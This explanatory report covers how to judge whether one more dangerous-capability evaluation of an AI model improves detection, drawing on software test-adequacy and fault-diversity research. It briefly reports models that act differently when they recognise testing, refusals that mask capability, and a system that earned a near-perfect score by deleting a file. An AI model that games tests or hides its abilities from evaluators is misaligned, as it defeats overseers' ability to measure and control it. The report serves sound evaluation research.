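# When another dangerous-capability evaluation improves detection

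## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the idea of an adequate test suite

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, often with outside testers, and use the results to set the model's safeguards. One evaluation is rarely enough for this, so companies run a suite, which is a set of evaluations whose results together support one verdict about the model.

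Suppose that a suite has eight tests and someone proposes a ninth, which will take expert time, computing and perhaps unpublished laboratory data. However carefully it is built, the new test improves detection only if it catches something that the other eight miss. Even a rough test may be worth having if it does this.

In this report, a hazard is a specific harmful ability that a model might have and that the suite should reveal. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing time. Because the evaluations test for harmful abilities, a high score is a warning sign. Detection occurs when an evaluation reveals a hazard that the model has, and a miss occurs when the evaluation fails to reveal it.

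### What a suite of 2026 contains

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), a safety document for a model that specializes in life-science research, lists eight biology tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which covers a general-purpose model, describes the same tests and gives thresholds and scores. It uses a different name for the biorisk knowledge test, but the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes the same questions under the name used in October.

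| Test | Kind | What the model has to do | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk knowledge | Knowledge | Answer 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that few people outside the field have | 80% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Troubleshooting | Explain how to repair an error in a published lab procedure | 54% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Troubleshooting | Find and fix an error in an unpublished procedure from a working scientist | 36.4% | 63.5% |
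| Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting | Troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a virology experiment, and no false one | 31% | 63.1% |
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | Prediction | Predict how well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | Prediction | Predict how single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
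| Coronavirus-ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | Prediction | Rank how readily bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage-plasmid Co-evolution | Prediction | Predict the next mutations in a virus of bacteria and in the DNA rings it evolves against | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The percentages count the model's refusals to answer as successes, so they are upper estimates. Each of the four prediction tests has its own scale, and a lower score is better on the last.

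OpenAI uses the first four tests for its "High" threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. It uses the other four for "Critical", which concerns help to experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Strictly, these are two suites, because they support two verdicts. Astra was above the line on three of the first four tests and none of the other four, and OpenAI treated it as High but not Critical. Anyone proposing a ninth test needs to specify which verdict it would support.

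The list no longer includes a design task. OpenAI files the last four tests under "novel design", but in all four the model only predicts a measurement. Until September, the suite had one design test, in which the model wrote DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins. OpenAI had a sound reason to retire it, because the scoring relied on another model's predictions of binding, with no laboratory measurements to support them.

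Outside testing of Astra shows how such a gap can leave a change in ability undetected. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave Astra a protein-design task with limits on time and computing. The two versions it tried were the first models in its experience to produce "designable" proteins, roughly structures that some real amino-acid sequence could fold into. Designing such proteins is a long way from making a weapon, but Astra scored 0.528 on the capsid test against 0.529 for its predecessor, so a reader of that test alone would have seen almost no change. SecureBio also ran its own virology questions, the source of OpenAI's virology test. Astra got 57.8%, compared with the 55.8% OpenAI had measured before adjusting for refusals. SecureBio's run was a useful check on OpenAI's result, but it didn't test a different ability.

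Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three exploratory tests from November that could serve as a ninth test. In Bio-Probe the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 results that academics have not yet made public. EUREKA-Bench is about inventing computational methods in biology. The third, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. Bio-Probe would be a fifth prediction test. The simulated laboratory differs more from the eight tests on the October list, since none of them has the model carry out a laboratory procedure from start to finish.

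A company can also run a test without using the result to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts "additional informational assessments" under a separate heading from the evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software has shown that it can write such attacks, but a model that fails may have failed for any of several reasons, including lack of ability. A failure is evidence that a hazard is absent only to the extent that the test would have revealed the hazard if it were present.

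The more likely a test is to miss a hazard, the less a model's failure on it shows that the hazard is absent. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain hazard, and a model without the hazard never succeeds at the test. If the test reveals the hazard nine times in ten when it is present, its miss probability is 10%, and a failure lowers the chance that the model has the hazard from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. With a miss probability of 80%, the same failure lowers the chance only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%.

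Refusals are the most obvious reason that evaluations miss capabilities. Astra correctly answered 63.3% of the 60 questions on the biorisk knowledge test, below the 80% threshold, but it refused to answer many of them or answered only in part. When OpenAI counted those responses as successes, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, above the threshold. For tests of the Critical threshold, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" model, a version that has not been trained to refuse. Even so, OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

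SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how refusals can hide a dangerous capability from testers. One test concerned evading the checks meant to stop orders of dangerous DNA. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early variant of the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The update improved the safeguards, but a tester who had only that variant would have learned nothing about the model's underlying ability. This is why SecureBio also had a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards.

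A very low score can be better evidence about the test than about the model. In a protein-binding evaluation that OpenAI has now retired, the model saw five candidate proteins at a time. Exactly one bound to the target, but the model did not know how many to look for. Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%, while picking one candidate at random would find the binder 20% of the time. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models answered in a way the scoring could not reward, perhaps by naming several binders or none, so the scores are weak evidence that the models knew nothing about binding.

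OpenAI argues that some failures are evidence that a model lacks a capability. It describes the SHP2 task as more constrained than open-ended design, since the model gets measurements for about half of the mutations and only has to fill in the rest. OpenAI reasons that a model that cannot do this probably cannot do the harder task either. The argument works if the harder task requires the easier one. But a model that designed proteins by running specialized software and testing many candidates might succeed without predicting any single mutation well.

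Successes also need careful interpretation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging task that scored a system on reproducing a file's content. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. Its success showed an ability, but not the one the testers meant to measure. Testers usually address this problem by reading the transcript to see what the model did. This helps less with failures, because the transcript shows only what the model tried.

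### When is a set of tests good enough?

Software testing has the same asymmetry. One crash proves that a program has a fault, while a thousand passing tests prove only that it works on those thousand inputs. In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when passing tests justify confidence in a program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs ...* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of test adequacy to that work.

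Goodenough and Gerhart's answer depends on two properties of the rule a tester uses to select tests. They called a rule reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, and valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals it. If a rule has both properties, a program that passes one test set satisfying it must be correct, because a fault would make the program fail at least one such set, by validity, and therefore every such set, by reliability.

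People usually can't show that a rule has both properties without already knowing a good deal about where the faults might be. Testers therefore settled on something more modest, adequacy criteria, which are measurable rules for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough for its purpose.

The simplest criteria count how much of the program the tests run. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Take a shop that gives members 10 off:

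```
def price(total, member):
    if member: discount = 10
    return total - discount
```

A single test, in which a member spends 100, runs every statement and gives the right answer, 90, so statement coverage is complete. But the program crashes for any customer who is not a member, because no line sets a discount for them. Branch coverage is stricter and requires every decision to go both ways, so the tester would have had to try a non-member.

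In mutation analysis, the tester makes copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

```
def adult(age):
    if age >= 18: return True
    return False
```

Tests with the ages 30 and 10 run every statement and both branches. Suppose there are three mutants: one changes `>=` to `>`, one changes 18 to 19, and one changes `>=` to `<`. Only the last gives a different answer for 30 or 10, so the score is one in three. A test with the age 18 catches all three.

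The same three lines also illustrate redundancy. Adding the age 40 to the original pair leaves the score at one in three, since 40 catches only the mutant that the pair already catches. It is therefore redundant relative to that suite. Once 18 is in the suite, 30 and 10 look redundant too, because 18 alone catches all three mutants. But without them, the suite would miss a fourth fault, in which the last line becomes `return True`, which only the age 10 exposes. Whether a test is redundant depends on the other tests in the suite and the faults on the list, so a test that seems useless may be needed when the list grows.

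Hamidi and colleagues add a distinction between triggering a fault and detecting it, which carries over well to AI. A test triggers a fault when the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one, but it detects the fault only if the expected answer written into the test exposes the difference. Similarly, an evaluation can miss an ability because the task never elicits it, or because the scoring doesn't register it when it appears in the model's work. Gekker and colleagues give an example of the second problem. Under pass/fail scoring, a system that gets 90% of a procedure right and slips on the last step receives zero.

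### Where the comparison with software strains

Measuring coverage requires a list of things to cover. A program's source code supplies one, so two engineers who count its branches will get the same number. There is no agreed list of what an AI model might be able to do, and even within one narrow field the list has no natural end. As Gekker and colleagues point out, software vulnerabilities are so numerous and varied, even within a single class, that a suite containing all of them is impractical. A team can write its own list of hazards and report what percentage its tests cover, but the usefulness of that percentage depends on the quality of the list.

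A program also has a specification, at least in principle, and a fault is a departure from it. Evaluators have to decide for themselves what score counts as dangerous, and their decisions change. In June, OpenAI proposed 50% as the level of concern on the protein-binding test and an 80% win rate on the DNA-design test. The September document gives the earlier thresholds as 30% and 90%, so one fell and the other rose within three months, on tests with the same design. For three of the newer prediction tests, the company says that setting a threshold is difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. No reference gives the correct threshold, so whether a suite "caught the hazard" depends partly on where evaluators set it.

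Elicitation is another difference between evaluating models and testing software. Most programs give the same output for the same input, so an engineer can rerun a failed test and see the same failure. A model's success, however, can change with the style of the code it is given or with a few irrelevant sentences. A model may also behave differently because somebody is testing it, which a program ordinarily does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

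Of the software testing methods, mutation analysis probably transfers best to dangerous-capability evaluations, because it requires only some known abilities that a tester can plant or hide in a model, not a complete list. These abilities may not resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

### Advice for people who build suites

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* is the most direct attempt to describe a good suite. Its four authors worked at Pattern Labs, a company that builds AI security evaluations, and based their advice on practical experience. They did not test the advice experimentally, but say that doing so would be valuable.

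Much of the work on an adequate test suite comes before any testing. The builder should know which decision the suite will inform, then work out who might cause harm and how, which abilities would make a critical difference to them, and at what level each ability becomes dangerous. Experts should settle those levels during design, before any scores are in.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that a test suite have broad coverage, because AI abilities can advance unevenly. A suite that tests an AI's ability to find software flaws should vary the type of flaw, the setting of the attack and the programming language. They usually prefer a mix of difficulties, including some tests below the threshold to show progress towards it. They also recommend balancing quality and quantity, because a single excellent evaluation or a large number of poor ones rarely supports a conclusion.

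They also want tests to overlap, because every evaluation relies on assumptions about how a model will approach the task. A capable model can therefore fail one test, and a weak model can pass another almost by accident. Running similar tests lets evaluators check one result against another. In OpenAI's troubleshooting tests, for example, Astra scored below the expert threshold on errors in published procedures and well above it on errors in unpublished ones. Either test alone would have given a clear answer that the other contradicts.

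Gekker and colleagues ask how anyone can verify that a suite holds enough similar challenges that a system failing them all very likely cannot handle others of the same kind, but they do not answer the question. They come closest to addressing the problem of the ninth test in a remark on suites whose composition changes from run to run. They write that the value of such changes depends largely on how different the added or removed evaluations are from each other.

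Tests can differ in ways that don't affect detection. A multiple-choice quiz and a simulated laboratory look very different, but a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail both. TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA look similar, but they gave conflicting results for Astra. The important difference is which hazards each test misses, and a description of the tests does not reveal that.

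## Calculating how much one more evaluation adds

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives a way to calculate how well several fault-finding methods work together, such as running a program on test cases and reading through its code. The same calculation works for evaluations that look for hazards in an AI model. It gives the marginal detection, which is the increase in the chance of revealing a hazard from adding one evaluation to a given suite.

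### One miss probability for each hazard

The calculation starts with a list of hazards and a weight for each. A hazard's weight is the chance of picking it at random from the hazards a model might have, so the weights add up to one. Each test has some probability of missing each hazard. For hazard h, this probability is a(h) for test A and b(h) for test B. Test A's overall miss rate is the weighted average of a(h) across the list.

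Suppose a model has hazard h, and two tests independently miss it with probabilities a(h) and b(h). Both miss it with probability a(h) × b(h). The joint miss rate is the weighted average of these products across hazards, which usually differs from the product of the two tests' overall miss rates.

Suppose two hazards are weighted equally, and test A misses one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Its overall miss rate is 50%. If test B has the same probabilities for the same hazards, the two tests together miss (0.81 + 0.01) / 2, or 41%. If B's probabilities are reversed, its overall miss rate is still 50%, but the two tests together miss only 9%. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 25% in both cases, which is much too low in the first and much too high in the second.

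For a larger suite, multiply the miss probabilities of all the existing tests for hazard h. The result, s(h), is the chance that the whole suite misses that hazard. A new test with miss probability n(h) then adds:

marginal detection = weighted average of s(h) × (1 − n(h))

So a new test gets credit for a hazard only if the suite tends to miss it and the new test tends to catch it. If the suite already reveals a hazard 99% of the time, even a perfect ninth test adds only 1% of that hazard's weight.

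Littlewood and colleagues also ran the calculation with faults weighted by how often they make the program fail, and the same results held. An evaluator could likewise give more weight to hazards that would do more harm, but the answer would then be a share of the potential harm rather than a probability of detection.

### Why repeating a test disappoints

If test A misses hazard h with probability a(h), two runs with fresh questions both miss it with probability a(h)². The joint miss rate across hazards is the average of a(h)², while independence would predict the square of the average a(h). The difference is the variance of a(h), which is never negative. Two runs of one test therefore both miss a hazard at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every hazard is equally hard for the test to detect.

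The reason is that a hazard missed by the first run of A is probably hard for A to detect. The second run will therefore probably miss it too, even though neither run affects the other.

The idea comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. The method was promising because the teams' programs were expected to fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both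 land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

That gap is small, but it grows when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented but plausible case in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five of them would cut failures by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, it cut failures by about two.

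In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, and each version ran on the same million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected under independence, a figure implied by the test statistic they report. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result applied to one application. They said it didn't show that N-version programming was useless, only that it might be less reliable than theory predicted.

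Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

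Rewording an evaluation's questions may add much less than changing its method, judging by a study of programs written by language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. A suite of evaluations differs from a vote because one success is enough to reveal a hazard, but both depend on how often their parts fail together.

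### When two different tests do better

For two different tests, the gap between the true joint miss rate and the independence forecast is the covariance of a(h) and b(h):

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same hazards are hard for both tests to detect. It is negative when the hazards that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the tests failed independently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already found the equivalent for N-version programming, where teams that use deliberately different methods are less likely to fail together. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance more plausible for fault-finding methods than for whole programs, since people often choose a method because it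 is good at finding a particular kind of fault.

A suite builder usually has to choose between adding test B and running test A again. The square of a(h) − b(h) can't be negative, so a(h)² + b(h)² is at least 2 × a(h) × b(h). Averaging over the hazards shows that the miss rate of A with B is at most the average of the miss rates of A run twice and B run twice. If running A twice and running B twice have the same miss rate, running one of each has a lower miss rate, unless the two tests have the same miss probability for every hazard.

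The advantage is half the average squared difference between the miss probabilities a(h) and b(h). Littlewood and colleagues use that squared difference as their measure of diversity. Among pairs of tests that are equally good when repeated, the best pair is the one whose miss probabilities differ most. With more than two methods and similar conditions of equal quality, spreading the runs as evenly as possible works best. For example, if five runs are divided among three methods, a 2-1-2 split beats 3-1-1.

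The condition about equal quality requires the tests to be equally good when each is run twice, so equal miss rates on a single run are not enough. Suppose test A misses two equally weighted hazards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and test B always misses the first and never misses the second. Each test misses 50% on its own. Running A twice misses 26%, while running A and B misses 30%, so repeating A is better than adding B.

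### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment that predated it. Psychologists had taught 88 computer science students the principles of railway signalling, then trained half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. They worked on two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults based on real ones from signalling contractors. Either method could in principle reveal any of the faults.

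The share of people who missed a fault is an estimate of that method's miss probability for it. These are the results for Program 2:

| Fault | Missed by a checker | Missed by a tester | Missed by two checkers | Missed by one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 14.0% |
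| 5 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 29.6% | 77.8% | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 80.6% | 4.9% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Average | 44.0% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 17.9% |

The last two columns are calculated as the square of the checkers' miss probability and the product of the two methods' miss probabilities. Two checkers do better than a mixed pair on faults 4, 6 and 7, which testers usually missed. But the two checkers do worse overall because of faults 2 and 8, which a second checker would probably miss if the first had.

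Program 1 gave a less dramatic result:

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of checking | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two rounds of checking | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One round of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One round of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
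| Covariance | +0.0040 | −0.0381 | −0.0168 |

In Program 2 the covariance is clearly negative, and the mixed pair beats the independence forecast by almost four percentage points. In Program 1 the covariance is slightly positive, so the mixed pair does a little worse than the forecast. It still does better than two rounds of checking, because those fall even further short of their own forecast. Independence would give 41.2% squared, or about 17%, but the calculated figure is 23.5%. A positive covariance is therefore not a reason to reject a new test.

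In both programs, checking was the better method on its own, but spending all the effort on it would have left more faults than using each method once.

With only 27 checkers, the experiment's estimate for any single fault could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. The covariance of 0.004 across eight faults is also too close to zero for its sign to mean much. The participants were students working on simulated programs.

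Littlewood and colleagues then used the data to show that negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing methods is best. They sorted the 16 faults into two classes. Four faults involved the labels that describe a train's route through sections of track. Checkers missed these 70% of the time, and testers missed them 29% of the time. For the other twelve, the miss rates were 33% for checkers and 55% for testers. In a hypothetical program with equal numbers of faults from each class, the covariance was still negative, at −0.0235, but two rounds of testing left 19.2% of the faults, while one round of each method left 19.4%. Testing was enough stronger than checking on this mix of faults that repeating it was slightly better than combining the two.

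### A worked example with ten hazards

Suppose a suite has to cover ten equally weighted hazards. Test A misses each of the first six with probability 0.1 and can't reveal the other four. Test B misses each of the first six with probability 0.7 and each of the other four with probability 0.5.

| Tests | Misses each of the six | Misses each of the four | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 46% |
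| B | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| A twice | 1% | 100% | 40.6% |
| A many times | close to 0% | 100% | 40% |
| B twice | 49% | 25% | 39.4% |
| A and B | 7% | 50% | 24.2% |
| A once, B twice | 4.9% | 25% | 12.9% |

B has a higher miss rate than A, but adding B to A improves detection four times as much as running A again (21.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4). When A misses a hazard, there is an 87% chance that the hazard is one of the four A can't reveal. After that first miss, a second run of A would miss the hazard 88% of the time, and B would miss it 53% of the time.

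Detecting more hazards also makes a clean result more informative. If the model is equally likely to have one of these ten hazards or none, and the tests raise no false alarms, failing A lowers the chance of a hazard to about 32%, and failing both A and B lowers it to about 19%.

With A and B both in the suite, the best next step is to run B again, which adds 11.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a second run of A. The advice to spread runs evenly doesn't apply here because the two tests are not equally useful to repeat.

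These conclusions depend on the weights, which reflect how likely each hazard is. Adding B is better than running A again if the four hazards that A can't reveal make up more than about 11% of the total weight. Below that, repeating A is better. Two teams could therefore agree on every miss probability and still choose different tests because they disagree about which hazards are likely.

### How far repetition can go

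Test A never gets below 40% in the example because it has blind spots, which are hazards that a given kind of evaluation can't reveal however often testers repeat it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper about using AI to check the security of computer systems, gives the general rule. If a test reveals a hazard with probability t in one run, it reveals the hazard at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. As n grows, that probability approaches one if t is above zero, but stays at zero if t is zero. The weighted average detection probability across all hazards therefore approaches one minus the total weight of the blind spots.

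Measurements of AI agents show that repeated attempts help and that tasks vary considerably in difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small language models with larger ones on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A small model called Tmax-9B solved about 55% of the tasks in one benchmark with one attempt per task, and 84% with 32 attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have badly underestimated it. If every task had been equally hard, 32 attempts with a 55% chance of success each would have solved practically all of them, but 16% remained unsolved.

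*Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. An Opus model succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks and never fully succeeded on eight others. No single success rate could plausibly produce both results, so an average rate across tasks would poorly predict the result of another attempt at a particular task.

A long run of failures doesn't prove that a test has a blind spot. If a test reveals a hazard once in 1,000 runs, 32 runs will all miss it about 97% of the time, which looks almost the same as a blind spot. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves more generally that, for any fixed number of runs, a blind spot and a sufficiently rare success are nearly impossible to tell apart. The difference hardly matters to someone with a budget of 32 runs, but it matters a great deal if people will try the same thing millions of times after release.

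The limit applies to a fixed procedure. If testers respond to a failure by giving the model better tools or further training, the miss probabilities change, and the calculation should treat the new procedure as a different test.

People sometimes summarize overlap between tests as an "effective number of tests". For n tests with an average pairwise correlation of c, the usual formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)c). With a correlation of 0.1, ten tests count as about five, and no number of tests counts as more than ten. The formula describes how precisely the tests estimate an average, but it doesn't give the chance that at least one of them reveals a hazard.

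*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this with two imaginary sets of tests. In both, a single test reveals a hazard 10% of the time on average, and the correlation between the results of any two tests is 0.1. In the first set, every hazard has some chance of detection, though often a tiny one. In the second, ten of every nineteen hazards each have a 19% chance of detection per test, and the other nine can never be detected.

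| Number of tests | Detection with no blind spots | Detection with blind spots | Forecast from the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% | 65% |

The paper gives the limits in the last row, and the rows for 10 and 100 tests follow from its formulas. After ten tests the two sets give similar results, but after a hundred, one has revealed nearly all the hazards and the other has stopped improving. The forecast from the effective number matches neither set. In this kind of model, an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 show only that the limit is between 53% and 100%.

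### What the calculation assumes, and what is unknown for AI

The model counts a hazard as detected if any one test reveals it, and it leaves out false alarms. A company that requires several tests to agree before it acts will miss more hazards than the formula predicts.

It also assumes that the tests miss a given hazard independently of one another. A shared cause of failure, such as a model refusing every question about pathogens, breaks this assumption. One remedy, which works only for conditions somebody has thought of, is to list each combination of hazard and condition separately, so that "can design a toxin and refuses" has its own weight and miss probabilities.

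A little evidence on this assumption comes from AI agents. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) planted 25 faults in the instructions of an AI agent that had to follow banking, insurance and healthcare rules. They had AI models write 180 test suites and scored each suite in two ways. First, an AI judge read the test scenarios and predicted whether they would expose each fault. Then the agent ran the scenarios, and the judge decided whether the fault had appeared.

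For the suites that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, the two verdicts agreed 67.7% of the time. The overall detection rates would produce 49.9% agreement by chance. Using a separate detection rate for each fault raises chance agreement to 64.8%, so most of the apparent connection arises because some faults are easier to expose than others, as we would expect from the model of Littlewood and colleagues. This is weak support for the model, because Luong and Sanyal used one agent and planted the faults five at a time, and when they retested one set of rules with a newer model, the two verdicts agreed no more often than they would by chance.

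The miss probabilities are the hardest inputs to get. The railway psychologists could estimate them because they knew which faults were in the programs and had 63 people look for those faults. In an ordinary evaluation of a new AI model, nobody knows which hazards the model has, so the score can't show which ones the test missed. Knowing that two evaluations rank models in a similar order doesn't help much either, because the calculation requires data on misses across hazards, and rankings only describe scores across models.

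Guessing what tests will catch by reading them is also risky. In the same experiment by Luong and Sanyal, the judge predicted that the Claude-written suites would expose 67% of the faults that left the agent open to adversarial attack, but they exposed 20% when the agent ran the scenarios. For faults in calculating a metric, the judge predicted 20% and the suites exposed 38%.

Other attempts to model detection have met the same difficulty. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed research on N-version programming and concluded that versions could not be assumed to fail independently and that their actual level of dependence was hard to assess. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a model for AI evaluations. The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity and describes a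 set of tests by its sensitivity at each level. They expect that quantifying detection accurately will usually be challenging. A single scale also leaves out the main reason to add a different kind of test, because equally severe hazards in biology and computer security would occupy the same point on it.

Miss probabilities also go out of date. Littlewood and colleagues warn that estimates from one program predict results for another only if the two are similar. A new AI model may refuse more often than the last one or approach a task differently, and either could change what a test misses.

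A team without enough data to estimate a miss probability for every hazard may still be able to estimate one for each of a few broad classes. In the railway data, averages for the two fault classes predicted that one round of each method would leave 18.8% of the faults, and the full data gave 18.9%. For two rounds of checking, the averages predicted 20.7%, but the full data gave 24.4%. Class averages hide the differences between faults within a class, and those differences make repetition less effective than the averages predict. Estimates based on classes are therefore likely to overstate how much a second run of the same test adds.

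## Choosing what to count: tests, coverage or planted faults caught

A team that cannot estimate miss probabilities still has to judge its suite. Software engineers have the same problem, because nobody can count the faults that a suite failed to find. Instead, they measure something they expect to rise and fall with fault detection, usually the number of tests, coverage, or the mutation score, which is the share of planted faults that the suite catches.

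Adding a ninth test always raises the number of tests, but it may not change coverage or the mutation score. The choice of proxy for detection therefore affects whether the test looks worthwhile, and researchers published contradictory findings between 2014 and 2018 about which proxies to trust.

### Coverage and the size of a suite

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java projects. For each project, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on from the tests its developers had written, making 31,000 suites in all. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it caught.

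Among test suites of mixed sizes, coverage closely tracked the number of planted faults caught. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites run more code and catch more faults, so size alone could produce this pattern. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero.

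They also calculated a second score, the share of planted faults a suite caught in the code it ran. This measures how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches. Among suites of the same size, the score generally had a low correlation with coverage. In the database HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35 without size fixed, so suites that ran more of the code tended to catch a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran.

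Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find neglected parts of a program but makes a poor target. Their evidence has two limits. They measured effectiveness with planted faults, so the study compares one stand-in for real fault detection with another. They also excluded every planted fault that the developers' full suite missed, up to 35% of the total, assuming that these faults didn't change the program's behavior. Some of them may have revealed real gaps in the suite, which a new test should fill.

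In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, presented at the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported nearly the opposite. They measured the existing test suite of each of more than 200 Java projects from GitHub. Statement coverage explained 94% of the variation in mutation score for these suites and 72% for automatically generated ones. Adding suite size explained almost no further variation. The 94% is probably too high, because they forced the fitted line through zero, which tends to raise the figure. The rank correlation was still high, at 0.82.

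The two teams asked different questions. Gopinath and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare several suites for one program, while developers have one suite and want to know whether it needs more work. A suite can't catch a fault in code that it never runs, so very low coverage guarantees a low mutation score. Among hundreds of projects with coverage ranging from almost none to almost complete, this limit is enough to produce a strong correlation between coverage and mutation score. Suites of 100 tests from the same project usually differ much less in coverage, and other differences between them matter more.

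### Planted faults and real faults

The mutation score is a good stand-in only if suites that catch planted faults also catch real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 230,000 planted faults and 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, they built pairs of suites that were identical except for one new or strengthened test. The first suite in each pair missed the fault and the second caught it.

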